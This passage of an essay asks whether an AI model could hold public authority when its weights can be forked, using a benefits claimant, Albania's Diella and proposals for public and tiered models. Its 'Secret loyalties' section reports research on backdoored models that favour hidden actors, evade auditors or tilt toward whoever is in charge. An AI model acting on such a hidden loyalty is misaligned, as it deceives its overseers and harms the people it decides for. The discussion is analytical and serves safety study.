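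The council's added instruction is a bigger problem because it doesn't change the weights. Their hash would match, the registrar's signature would be valid, and an attestation that covered only the weights would pass. The registrar therefore has to sign the instructions, the list of tools and the settings too, and the chip has to check them all. These checks still don't cover the facts of each claim. If a council database wrongly records the sister's wages as Ines's own, the official version will refuse her even though it is working as the assembly intended.

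Publishing the weights let the council make its fork, but it also makes some of this checking easier, which helps other people catch the council using the fork. Thousands of people can save the file on the day of ratification. If the office later uses different weights under the same version number, a report from its machines will not match the saved file. If it publishes the new weights, people can run both files on the same invented claims and see which decisions have changed. The owner of a closed model could publish a hash too, but outsiders would have no file to compare with it and would need the owner's help to test for a silent change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts this sort of scrutiny among the benefits of open release.

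Few claimants will compute a hash. Abiri recommends public rulebooks, stable logs of changes, and short letters in plain language that explain serious decisions. Abiri wants these to promote public acceptance, but they would also help people find out which version is in office. If a letter included a version number and a date, Ines could take it to someone who knows how to check them.

### One copy, many copies, everyone's copies

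How well the reply works depends on who runs the model. Suppose the national office runs one central copy. The council sends in Ines's file and gets back a signed decision, and her bank and landlord can check the signature. The foreign website can copy the office's logo but not its signature, so a bank that checks would reject the website's letters. A claimant from the border province may still believe the website's refusal and never apply again. Apart from such frauds, all decisions come from a single office that people can find. But whoever controls the central copy controls every decision in the country.

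If 300 councils each run their own copy, as the law permits, each has to install corrections itself, whereas the host of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once, as Tse and colleagues note. If 95% of councils install the assembly's update within a month, 15 are still deciding claims with the old version. Ines could then get opposite answers from two versions that the registrar signed, even though nobody has forked the model. The councils may also connect the model to different databases, and Tse and colleagues point out that a change of surroundings can alter a model's risks even if its capabilities stay the same.

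This does not defeat the reply, since countries already have hundreds of magistrates who apply one criminal code and sometimes disagree, and appeal courts to deal with the disagreements. A country with many official copies needs something similar, such as a rule that the version in force on the date of a claim decides it, and a body that can overturn a council's decision. But unlike magistrates, who make different mistakes, identical copies share their flaws, so a claimant who moved to another city to get a fairer hearing would be treated the same way there.

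Giving authority to copies that citizens run at home is much harder. Suppose the law made the output of any unaltered copy binding. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same claim can get different answers. If a copy would award a doubtful claim in one run out of ten, a claimant who ran it 20 times would have about an 88% chance of at least one award, and she could submit only that one. She would also type in the facts herself. The government could demand a fixed random setting, verified facts and a single registered run, but the decision would then come from the registration procedure, with the home computer serving as little more than a terminal.

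Citizens' copies are more useful as a check on the office. Many countries let taxpayers calculate and report what they owe, and the tax authority may accept or correct the figure. Ines could similarly use her copy to predict what the office should decide and to support an appeal if it decides something else. Putting an official version that she could not alter on her computer would not give her any more power. Stanger says much the same of commercial AI agents, where the vendor still has the power when an agent runs on a person's own machine under permissions the vendor wrote.

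### Albania's minister without a ministry

Albania has announced an AI minister, though no country has an AI ruler. Albania's National Agency for the Information Society launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot to guide people through online public services. The agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of the cabinet and promised it would make public tenders free of corruption.

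On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama prime minister, and Article 2 of the decree also made Rama responsible for the establishment and functioning of Diella. CP24's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports that when journalists asked whether this violated the constitution, Begaj stopped short of calling Diella's role a ministerial post. Three days later Begaj appointed the other ministers, and Diella was not on the list. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires all cabinet members to be natural persons.

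English reports differ on what Rama became responsible for. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* quotes Article 2 as referring to a "Ministry of Artificial Intelligence", which would be an office, while DW's translation has "virtual minister", which would be its occupant. Either way, Rama answers for it. In the same month he showed parliament a video of the avatar that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional", but the decree is a better guide to the avatar's standing.

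Diella has acquired little visible power since then. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that it had a real decision-making role, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot". In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described its work on tenders as a plan whose details were not fully settled. By then, prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built Diella, in an investigation into rigged tenders. Diella's own development was not among those tenders, and nobody had been indicted. Rama still defended the project at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 as a way to make services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports.

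In Diella's case, the four candidates for holding authority lead to different people and organisations. Microsoft and OpenAI supplied the technology, a state agency runs the system, and Prime Minister Rama answers for the office. The character has the face and voice of an actor, Anila Bisha, who has taken the government to court for using them without permission (the government denies misusing them). If Bisha won and the government had to give the avatar a new face, or if engineers swapped in a different language model, Rama would be just as responsible as before. This is weak evidence about whether software could ever rule, since Diella seems to decide nothing. But it fits the view that an office is separate from the software associated with it, and in this case the authority stayed with a human being.

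### Whose authority is it?

Albania's arrangement raises a serious objection to this reply. The office explains why the official version counts and a fork does not, but people create the office, choose the version, write its instructions, run its servers and replace it when they like, so the authority may be theirs. Drivers have a duty to stop at a red light, but that duty comes from the public body that installed the light, and nobody thinks the light itself has authority over them. Buytaert argues that people decide what data and tools a model can use and whether it may act without approval, and that responsibility should lie with whoever controls those choices. If they also hold the authority, the official version has none of its own, like the traffic light.

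Hobbes makes a similar argument about elected kings in *Leviathan*. He reasons that if a group has the right to choose the next king, the sovereignty must have belonged to that group all along, since nobody can give away what they have no right to possess. Such a king is only the group's minister. By the same reasoning, the benefits model is only the assembly's minister.

Still, ministers and judges have authority even though somebody else gave it to them. A president may appoint a judge without gaining the right to decide the judge's cases. Richard Tuck's *The Sleeping Sovereign* (2016) traces a related distinction between a people that settles fundamental questions now and then and a government that rules in between. The citizens could be sovereign in this sense while the model governs. So the rejoinder works only if people keep so much control that nothing is left for the model to decide,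 and the fact that they designated the model isn't enough to establish that.

Who holds the authority depends on the rules for changing the model. Suppose a minister dislikes the model's decision to pay Ines. If the minister can order the model to reverse it, or can have the model retrained that afternoon, then the minister is deciding. If the law forbids anyone to touch the model before the next scheduled revision, and only an appeal court can overturn its decisions, its position is closer to a judge's. It is still less secure, because a government that wants different rulings from a judge has to persuade, remove or outlast that judge, while engineers can retrain a model to reach different conclusions, and the new version can take over with the office's seal and a valid signature.

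Hashes and attestation don't protect against this, because the people who control the designation also decide which hash is official. Stanger describes a comparable weakness in Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up in 2020 to review its decisions about users' posts. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting the board. Similarly, a registrar who answers to the minister could certify that the official file was running, but could not stop the minister from making a different file official.

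The model's discretion also matters. A program that only checks whether a form is complete adds nothing to the rule somebody wrote, so the comparison with a traffic light fits. But the benefits model has to decide whether five hours of work a week amounts to earning a living, a question the assembly may never have considered. When the model settles such a case, no human being has made the decision. Saying that the assembly decided Ines's claim would then be a legal fiction, though perhaps a useful one, because it gives her somebody to complain to.

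This reply helps defenders of open weights, because if authority rests with the people who designate the official version, a fork cannot take it away by existing, any more than a forged decree can abolish a parliament. A government could publish its model's weights and keep whatever right to rule it had before. But the reply also helps the critics, because it locates stability in a human institution with a registrar and a secret key, and the model is a replaceable part of that institution. The assembly could designate the party's fork tomorrow. The values that citizens ratified are then only as secure as the procedure for choosing the next version, and the claim that an AI rules them becomes rather weak.

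Someone who wants the AI itself to hold the authority could let it choose its own successors. Hobbes thought that a king who could pass the sovereignty to whomever he liked was no longer an elected king. A model with that power would be much more than a minister. But the citizens would have chosen the values of only the first version, and they would need the AI's permission to correct any later version.

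## The case for forkability as a check on concentrated power

Even if a government protects its official version well from outsiders, the minister who controls it could have it retrained to favour the minister's own supporters, and citizens would have no other model to turn to. Defenders of forking start from this danger, and think that being able to copy and alter a model protects people from those who control it. Open-source programmers have relied on this idea for decades.

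### Why an open-source leader is not a dictator

Open-source licences let anyone copy, change and redistribute the software. Many open-source projects have one leader with the final say, whom programmers half-jokingly call a benevolent dictator. In *Social and Political Infrastructure*, a chapter of a handbook on running such projects, Karl Fogel argues that none of these leaders is a true dictator. He imagines a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory at any moment and run the copy themselves. She would have to govern quite differently from one whose subjects could not leave.

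Forkability can limit a leader's power even if nobody leaves. A fork divides the developers and duplicates their work, so it usually hurts both sides. If a leader starts making bad decisions, contributors complain, somebody mentions a fork, and the leader normally compromises before it happens. Fogel therefore thinks the possibility of a fork matters much more than actual forks, which he says are very rare. A leader may still make nearly every decision, but only because the others choose to defer.

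People do sometimes leave a project and take its code with them. Sun Microsystems bought the company behind the database MySQL in 2008, and the next year Oracle announced that it would buy Sun. Michael Widenius, MySQL's original developer, worried about how the project would be run and whether it would stay open, so he copied the code and developed it as MariaDB. In 2010, contributors to the office software OpenOffice had similar worries and created LibreOffice. The companies could keep the old names but could not stop the work from continuing elsewhere.

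It is hard to measure how much this freedom restrains leaders. *Exit, voice, and forking* (Berg and Berg, 2020) reports two studies of why people fork programs. Nyman and Mikkonen examined 566 forked programs on the hosting site SourceForge and identified 381 motives, of which only four were community disagreements or breaches of trust. Viseur examined 26 larger and more mature projects and traced 46% of the forks to governance problems or cultural differences. The low count in the larger study fits Fogel's argument, since a threat to fork that works leaves no fork to count, but the count would also be low if most leaders had never needed restraining. Viseur's figure is probably the better guide to a ruling model, because people are more likely to fight over something that many others depend on.

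### Exit and voice

The usual terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or they can vote, protest and complain, which he called voice. He thought his fellow economists relied too heavily on exit. Milton Friedman, for example, had proposed school vouchers so that parents could express their views about a school by moving their child to another one. Hirschman objected that parents could express their views more directly by stating them.

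Forking is an unusual kind of exit because developers who fork a program keep all the code and lose mainly its name and some of its users, whereas an emigrant leaves behind a house, courts and most of the neighbours. *Open source communities and forks* (2021) describes the fork as a new form of exit that licences allow. Berg and Berg compare it to a group that secedes from a society and takes a modified version of its institutions.

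Cheap exit does not always give people power, though. William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder (2017) built a formal model of when a government gives way to citizens who might leave. In simplified form, it depends on two comparisons:

- The citizen's threat is credible only if leaving would cost less than putting up with the government's policy.
- The government gives way only if losing the citizen would cost it more than changing the policy.

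Forking makes it easier for citizens to leave, but it doesn't make the government need them. A software leader who drives away the best contributors may have no project left, which is why the threat of a fork works so well in Fogel's examples. But if Ines threatened to stop using the national benefits model, the office would have little reason to give in, because it would save the cost of her benefit if she left.

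Exit also gives some people much more power than others. Clark, Golder and Golder give the example of the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market. Even Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low, because the family could have taken its money abroad. Similarly, an employer with engineers and a data centre could run its own version of a ruling model far more easily than Ines could, so its threat to leave would be stronger even though each has one vote.

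Hirschman also worried that easy exit can weaken voice. If the parents who care most about a bad public school move their children to private ones, the officials in charge may be glad to hear fewer complaints. Similarly, an engineer who notices that a public model treats part-time workers badly might correct her own copy without telling the assembly, and people who cannot run a copy would lose a useful ally.

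Still, forks can help people make a stronger case for change. If the engineer ran her corrected copy on a thousand old claims and published the differences, the assembly would have a working alternative to consider, not just a complaint. Whether anything followed would depend on the assembly's rules. Frey and Schneider (2020) observe in *Effective Voice* that online communities give people many ways to express themselves but generally no direct control over policy. Where ordinary members lack that control, leaving may be the only real power they have.

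### Dissidents, owners and customers

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, trains activists to use AI. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), he describes a dissident who has until dawn to plan a protest. If she asks ChatGPT or Claude for help, her questions go to a company's servers. Gladstein warns that the company can read them, a government can ask for them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. She may also be unable to open a paid account, which generally requires a credit card from a bank the company trusts. She can avoid these problems by running an open-weight model on her own laptop.

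Gladstein reports that activists have used AI assistants to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for communicating when the internet goes down. He admits that models small enough to run on a phone are too weak to power the assistants activists need. His evidence comes from his own work with activists, so it shows that some of them find AI useful, but not how often it helps them against a government that also has AI.

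Most of Gladstein's argument concerns running a model in private, which doesn't require anyone to alter it. But if the dissident downloads a model whose developer trained it to avoid the subject of her government's crimes, she needs somebody to retrain it, as the company Perplexity did when it made R1 1776 from a Chinese model. Even then, her copy helps her resist a ruler but makes no decisions for anybody else, and it doesn't compete with the official version as the city council's fork did.

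In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander frames the issue as one of property. Users can own an open-weight model, but they use a closed model on terms that its company can change. If much of life comes to depend on AI, Alexander thinks this could be the difference between "free yeomen" (small farmers who owned their land) and "corporate serfs". Anyone who rents the model that teaches their children or runs their business has to stay on good terms with the company that owns it.

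Alexander is nevertheless neutral about open weights. He expects criminals to use them for hacking and governments to ban them after the first serious damage, but he thinks the potential benefits are large enough that defenders of open weights deserve a chance to prove him wrong. He also points out that people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on the frontier, and that the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones. This weakens the comparison with yeomen, who could keep living off the land they owned, because people who download a model still depend on a developer for the next one.

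Businesses make a similar argument about their suppliers. In July 2026, a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 nearly matched the performance of the best American models. Its release prompted an industry campaign against US restrictions on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories say that open weights keep customers from being locked into one provider and let them control their own data. They also warn that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" and leaves critical technology with a handful of companies.

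Many of these companies sell chips, computing services or applications that run open models, so they have a commercial reason to want more of them. Agreement from Dario Amodei counts for more, because he heads Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign. In a statement for Anthropic, Amodei accepts that open weights give customers greater control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputes the signatories' claims about safety, especially the idea that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories concede that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse, so both sides accept the fact that makes forks a problem for authority.

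A company's ability to switch suppliers is very different from a citizen's ability to resist a ruler. A 2024 Chatham House essay comes closer to the political argument. It treats concentration of power as a basic risk of AI and says that governments should make dispersing that power a goal in itself, as they do when they break up monopolies. Whether open release disperses power is an empirical question. The political argument also needs an account of what someone who controlled a closed model could do with it.

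### Secret loyalties

Seizing power, as in a coup, has usually required thousands of people to cooperate, and each of them could refuse. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made this point in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. AI systems could do the work of soldiers, civil servants and journalists without refusing, so a small group might carry out a plan that most people would find abhorrent. In one of Hadshar's scenarios, the head of an AI company has built hidden loyalties into the systems that a government uses.

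*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that somebody must have caused this on purpose. The loyalty may depend on one narrow trigger or operate all the time, and the model may carry out one fixed action or choose its own actions.

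In the benefits office, a model with a narrow loyalty might approve any claim containing a certain phrase. A model with a broad loyalty might detect that an election was near and approve more doubtful claims in districts the minister needed to win. The broad loyalty would be much harder to catch, because each decision could have a respectable explanation and only the pattern would be suspicious.

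Nobody has shown that a government or company has done anything this elaborate. But Kwon and colleagues report that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these loyalties evade auditors who see only a model's inputs and outputs. They also cite a model in public use that systematically looked up one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

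Other experiments have found milder bias towards whoever is in charge. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), eight leading models from different companies gave investment advice to a fictional firm across 5,757 trials. Every model got the same facts about the investment, but two sentences in its instructions told it whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Models reporting to the chief executive were more likely to recommend cutting the investment when doing so would protect the executive's bonus, though nobody had asked them to protect it. A minister might get a similar result by adding a line to the benefits model's instructions saying that it reported to the minister.

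*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) measured whether models play down their own makers' controversies, on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of 1 would mean a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to other companies. Models from xAI scored 0.15. This tilt is slight and may not be deliberate, but it would matter if the same model settled every doubtful claim in a country.

Defenders of forking argue that published weights limit the damage from hidden loyalties, because outsiders can search the model for them and train their own copies to remove any they find, without the minister's permission. Outsiders can do neither with a closed model. However, the demonstrations that Kwon and colleagues describe used open-weight models, and a party that offers a "cleaned" fork could train in a loyalty to itself.

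Many forks also provide less variety than they seem to. If a hundred councils each adapt the same model to local needs, all hundred versions may keep a loyalty that the original developer built in. Models with independent origins would protect against this, as would retraining that actually removes the loyalty, but having many copies guarantees neither.

### Is the protection worth losing a stable authority?

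Someone who accepts all this can draw a modest or an ambitious conclusion. The modest one is that protection from concentrated power is worth the loss of a stable authority. The ambitious one is that nothing is lost, because authority is more legitimate when the people under it are free to fork and choose to stay.

The modest claim is a judgment about which failure is worse. Ines's conflicting rulings are a serious problem for her, but an appeal court could sort them out within months. If a minister captured the only capable model and used it to control the courts, there might be nobody left who could reverse it. Even a small yearly risk of that would add up. If a single closed model in power had, to invent a figure, a 1% chance each year of falling permanently under one person's control, the chance over 50 years would be about 40%.

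But publishing weights is irreversible too. Amodei worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years. Defenders of forking therefore have to compare the risk that a captured government might last forever with the risk of other disasters that nobody could undo, and there is very little evidence for estimating either.

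Another difficulty is that a fork's power to protect people and its power to disrupt authority both depend largely on whether institutions act on its output. Suppose the minister's corrupted model refuses Ines a payment, and she runs the original version at home, which approves it. If the payment system ignores her copy, the office's authority isn't threatened, but she doesn't get the money. If the system accepts her copy's decision, she gets paid, but so does anyone with a fork that awards them a benefit they don't deserve.

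Forks still offer some protection without overruling the office. Ines could use a saved copy of the version the assembly ratified to prepare an appeal, and her neighbours could use it to organise a campaign. A later assembly could also reinstall that version instead of starting again from whatever the minister left behind. In the meantime, the official version's decisions would remain binding.

The threat of leaving, which is the main check on the leaders of software projects, may weaken as AI improves. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar argues that people now have leverage because governments and employers need their labour. If AI did nearly all the work, governments could live on revenue from AI companies, much as some oil-rich autocracies live on oil, and would have less reason to listen to citizens. In the terms of Clark, Golder and Golder's model, the government would lose almost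 nothing if a citizen left. Citizens with capable models of their own would be less helpless, but they would be relying on what they could do for themselves rather than on the government's fear of losing them. Hadshar wants wider access to computing power for this sort of reason, since a downloaded model is of little use to somebody who can't run it.

On balance, the modest claim is plausible for copies that people keep, study and use privately, because these give some protection and do little to weaken the official version's authority. It is much less plausible for forks that make binding decisions, since these create Ines's problem and protect only the people whose fork wins.

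### Does staying count as consent?

If the ambitious claim were true, it would solve an old problem: most people, as Estlund noted, never consented to their government. One traditional reply is that people consent by staying. David Hume rejected it in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He argued that a poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day has no more real choice about leaving than a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would have to jump into the sea to leave it.

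Forking seems to meet Hume's objection that staying under a government doesn't show consent when leaving is impractical. If everyone under a ruling model could have an equally good one at little cost, those who stayed with the official version would be showing that they preferred it. Fogel makes a similar point about software projects, where everyone may follow one leader but has a real choice not to.

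In *On the benevolent dictator model* (2007), Theodore Ts'o, an early developer of the Linux operating system, defends one-person leadership of software projects and says he was probably the first to call Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, a benevolent dictator. But he warns against political analogies, because nobody has a basic human right to belong to a software project and nobody has to stay in one. Debian, a project that makes a version of Linux, lets people vote only if they have passed a skills test and accepted its stated values, which would be a serious wrong if a country did it to its citizens.

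Ts'o thinks a dictator is tolerable in software because people can leave, whereas most people who lived under real dictatorships could not. The law is more like a real dictatorship in this respect, because it binds even people who voted against it, think it foolish, or would rather live under the party's fork. Ines can download any model she likes, but her city council will still refuse her benefit until somebody with authority over the council tells it to stop.

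A defender could propose to change that by letting people choose which fork's decisions bind them. Taxpayers who thought the benefits system too generous could then move to a fork that taxed them less, while people who needed help could move to one that paid them more. The fork with the most claimants would soon have few taxpayers left to fund it. Everybody would have consented to their ruler, but no authority could tax unwilling people to support Ines.

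The ambitious claim has a problem whether or not the law lets citizens escape a decision by forking. If they can, the official version has authority only over people who are willing to obey it, and it can't settle disputes with anyone else. If they can't, staying is not evidence of consent. The claim works best for groups that people can leave without forcing their choice on others, such as a chess club whose members disagree about how a model should pair them for matches. It is harder to apply even to a town's allotments, because residents who dislike the model's ranking can copy the model but would still be competing for the same plots of land.

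Cryptocurrencies are the closest thing to Fogel's territory that people can copy. A cryptocurrency's territory is mostly a shared record of who owns what, so a group that disagrees with a change can keep both the program and the record. Berg and Berg describe how Ethereum split this way in 2016. Most users accepted a change that reversed a large theft, while those who objected continued the old record under the name Ethereum Classic. Anyone who owned coins before the split owned them on both sides afterwards, so people could leave without giving up their possessions, and those who stayed had declined a real alternative.

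Yet even there, forking has become less practical. According to *Disruptive Secession Displaced*, early writers saw this kind of fork as an easy and credible way out, but such splits become less common as networks mature. Other businesses invest in one version and build services that depend on it. Some tokens stand for dollars that a company holds in a bank, and copying the record of those tokens does not copy the dollars. People can still leave, but they give up more as the network grows. A national benefits model would have this problem from its first day, because banks, landlords and the tax office would all rely on the official version.

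Territory is a bigger problem for forking than money. Berg and Berg treat the British settlement of Australia in 1788 as a successful fork of Britain, because the colony eventually reproduced British institutions such as jury trials and parliaments, with its own changes. They also stress that many of the settlers were convicts who had no choice, and that the settlers took the land from the Indigenous people, who had no say. Copying the institutions took nothing from Britain, but using them required land that belonged to other people. Defenders of forkability who say that dissatisfied citizens can just make their own copy have to explain where those citizens will use it and who already lives there.

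Only a fairly small part of the ambitious claim survives. A ruler that forbade people to keep or study copies would remove a way to learn about alternatives, which might reduce its legitimacy. Citizens who have seen a rival version work and still vote to keep the official one have made a better-informed choice than citizens with nothing to compare it to. But in this case the official version's authority comes from the vote, which the forks only help to inform.

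### Divided power

Hobbes would have objected to forks even if they made people freer. He thought peace required an undivided sovereign, and he compared corporations that exercised independent judgment inside a state to worms in a man's entrails, as the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* recounts. If the national office and the city council both claim the final word on Ines's benefit, no higher judge can decide between them, and the side with more force is likely to win. On this view, dividing power exposes people to a fight over who rules them rather than protecting them from a ruler.

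James Madison gave the classic reply in *Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution. He assumed that people with power would try to gain more, so he wanted to divide it among offices whose holders had the means and the motive to resist one another. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Alexis de Tocqueville later admired the many associations he found in America. As the Cosmos Institute describes his view, each had a limited area of responsibility, and their overlapping claims let people appeal from one authority to another.

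Divided power can last for centuries without ending in conflict. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared water, forests and fisheries. Around Valencia in Spain, associations of farmers divide up the water within each canal and watch for cheating. A water court that has met outside the cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries settles disputes between them. Ostrom also found many arrangements that failed, so dividing power does not guarantee success.

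The federal reply supports forking less than it first appears to. Valencia's farmers know which association controls their canal and which court hears their complaints. A farmer who dislikes a ruling cannot copy the court's rules, appoint his own judges and take more water. Federalism divides power by giving each body responsibilities and settling what happens when they overlap. Anyone can fork a model, but doing so does not give the fork any responsibilities. For the city council's model to be part of a federal system, the law would have to specify which benefits decisions belonged to the city and who could overturn them.

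Cryptocurrency networks have moved in this direction by themselves. *Disruptive Secession Displaced* finds that some formerly independent networks have become layers on top of larger ones, with their own rules for some matters and a shared base for others. It argues that this happened because people can get much of what they wanted from a split without going through one. The Cosmos Institute likewise wants professional bodies, universities and open-source communities to govern how people use AI in their own fields. It admits that a few companies would still control the most powerful models, however many such bodies there were.

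Copies of a model could still strengthen the checks that a constitution already provides. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best AI systems, so that the executive is not the only branch with a large AI workforce. An appeal court with its own copy of the benefits model could rerun Ines's claim without the minister's help, and an opposition party could check whether refusals rose in unfriendly districts. Madison's officials would then have the means to resist one another. But a court could rerun claims on a copy that nobody else was free to alter, so this argument for dividing power over a model does not by itself justify giving everyone its weights.

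## Proposals to share control without letting everyone alter the ruling model

Several proposals would spread control over a model among more people or institutions without relying on an unlimited freedom to fork it. They are meant to do for a whole society what the appeal court's copy does for one claimant. Nobody designed them for a ruling AI, and each would give such a ruler only part of the stability it needs.

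### Publicly owned models

Open-source software helped the public partly because people could run it on ordinary computers. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) points out that a large AI model needs expensive chips to run and engineers to adapt and maintain it, so the weights alone are of little use to most people. The company that published the weights can also put a stricter licence on its next model, or stop publishing.

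Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for running and maintaining models as well as for training them. Universities, national laboratories, public utilities and non-profit groups would host the models and answer to the public for them. Everyone could use and adapt the models, and private companies would make voluntary or legally required commitments about openness and safety.

A working example comes from Switzerland, where the two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on a public supercomputer, in September 2025. They published the weights, the code and enough detail about the training data for others to rebuild it. The researchers also wrote a "Swiss AI Charter" to guide the model's answers on contested questions. The charter has not been ratified by referendum, although Switzerland holds referendums several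 times a year.

Public ownership makes it clear who maintains the official version and who is responsible for it, but it doesn't prevent forks, because anyone can download Apertus and retrain it. Users also choose whether to apply corrections. When someone asks the developers to remove personal data, the developers add it to an output filter and advise users to download the latest filter every six months.

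A country could instead run a public model and keep its weights closed. That would prevent most forks, but somebody could capture the public body that held the only copy. Tan and colleagues take this objection seriously, but reply that public institutions produced GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope, and that organisations such as CERN, the European physics laboratory, show that good design can resist capture.

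These examples show that public bodies can build excellent technology, but they are weaker evidence that a public body would refuse a minister who wanted to use it against opponents. Until 2000, for instance, the US military deliberately made GPS less accurate for civilians. Tan and colleagues' list of ways to organise public AI includes close government control of private companies, with China as an example, so public AI does not have to be democratic.

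Some proposals would have several countries build models together, as European countries built Airbus. Joint ownership would prevent any single minister from retraining a model, but it would also prevent the citizens of any single country from doing so. If Ines's assembly wanted to change how the model treated part-time work, it might first have to persuade a board of foreign governments.

### Opening a model in stages

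Another approach makes openness depend on how safe a model has proved to be. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest that government AI safety institutes set risk thresholds, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers could publish models that fell below the thresholds. For a riskier model, they might let only approved researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with patients' data, or let people experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the weights private. Some models might never be safe enough to publish.

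*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts the burden of proof on the developer. If tests show that people can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, the model gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves to a stricter tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Tse and colleagues also assign duties to the sites that host models, because a developer's precautions are not enough for moderate-risk models.

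As long as the weights stay closed, this approach secures most of what a stable authority needs. There is one version, people can find out who runs it, and the operator can correct or withdraw it. An engineer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a gradual release that starts with research papers, moves to an API and ends with the weights. The operator would keep control until that last step.

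Letting only approved people download the weights is risky too. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. Suppose 200 researchers held a ruling model's weights, and each had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

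These tiers also don't measure what a ruling model needs. A benefits model that couldn't help anyone make a weapon might pass every safety test. Its developer could then publish it in full, and the city council could alter a copy. To protect the citizens' mandate, the test would have to check whether anyone could retrain the model away from the ratified values, and a model that could be retrained this way would stay closed.

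The main objection is that people who can inspect a model but not alter it have no alternative if they find a fault. An approved auditor might discover that the minister's model favoured certain districts, but she couldn't give anyone a corrected version. The minister might also control who gets approved. The law could reduce both problems by giving courts, universities and opposition parties access as a right, and letting them retrain copies in a sandbox and publish the results. The assembly would then have a tested alternative to vote on.

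This still gives people voice rather than exit, though exit was never much use to Ines. People who need to use a model privately lose the most. Gladstein's dissident, for example, could hardly ask her own government for approval.

### Local stewards

Stanger would rather have many small models than one large one. Each would be a "Kami", an AI that serves one community and is accountable to it, with limits on its computing power and reach. A Kami also has an expiry date, so the community has to decide whether to keep it. The idea comes from Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford.

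Stanger imagines a county historical society with a Kami that draws on a century of local deeds, surveys and newspapers. When a resident asks about her grandmother's farm, the Kami's answer cites the box and folder of each source. If she spots a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The Kami is retired after three years unless the society's board renews it.

Public libraries could host many of these systems. The United States has about 9,000 public libraries, which already share catalogues and lend to one another without a company in charge. Stanger once thought universities should run the federation, but now thinks they depend too heavily on AI companies for computing power. Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a full national system $50 billion to $75 billion over five.

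People would know which board was responsible for their local Kami and could go to its meetings. But the federation would give consistent rulings only if each Kami had its own job. The historical society's Kami has no rival because nobody else is responsible for that archive. If every library's Kami could decide benefits claims, Ines could get a separate ruling from each library she could reach by bus. A federation of ruling models would need a settled division of responsibilities and a court for disputes, as Valencia's farmers have.

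Stanger also wants people to be able to move their history with an AI to another provider, as they can keep a phone number when they change networks. This would give users of an assistant that offers advice a real way to leave. It would help little with a model that decides benefits, because Ines could take her records to another steward but couldn't choose whose ruling bound the council.

According to Stanger, the practices behind the proposal already work at national scale in Taiwan. In 2024, after a wave of investment scams that used deepfakes, the government recruited 447 citizens by text-message lottery to discuss how online platforms should respond. Support for forcing platforms to reveal how their algorithms worked fell by 27.5 points once people had weighed the disadvantages. Nearly nine in ten backed making platforms detect and label AI-generated content, and within months new legislation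 reflected the group's concerns. This is good evidence that ordinary citizens can deliberate and influence a law, but it is little evidence about a federation of AI stewards, because people did the deliberating.

Small boards are also easy to capture. A few dozen organised residents can win a library board election in which hardly anyone votes. The harm would be limited, since they would control one Kami out of thousands. A hidden loyalty in a base model shared by all the Kamis would do far more damage.

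### Training every large model on the public constitution

Abiri's plan for a publicly written constitution would require companies and the government to train every model they build above a certain size or level of capability on the latest version before anyone could deploy it in the country. The state could protect developers from some lawsuits if they complied, or fine them if they didn't. Independent auditors would check the models by testing them on invented cases or watching their real decisions.

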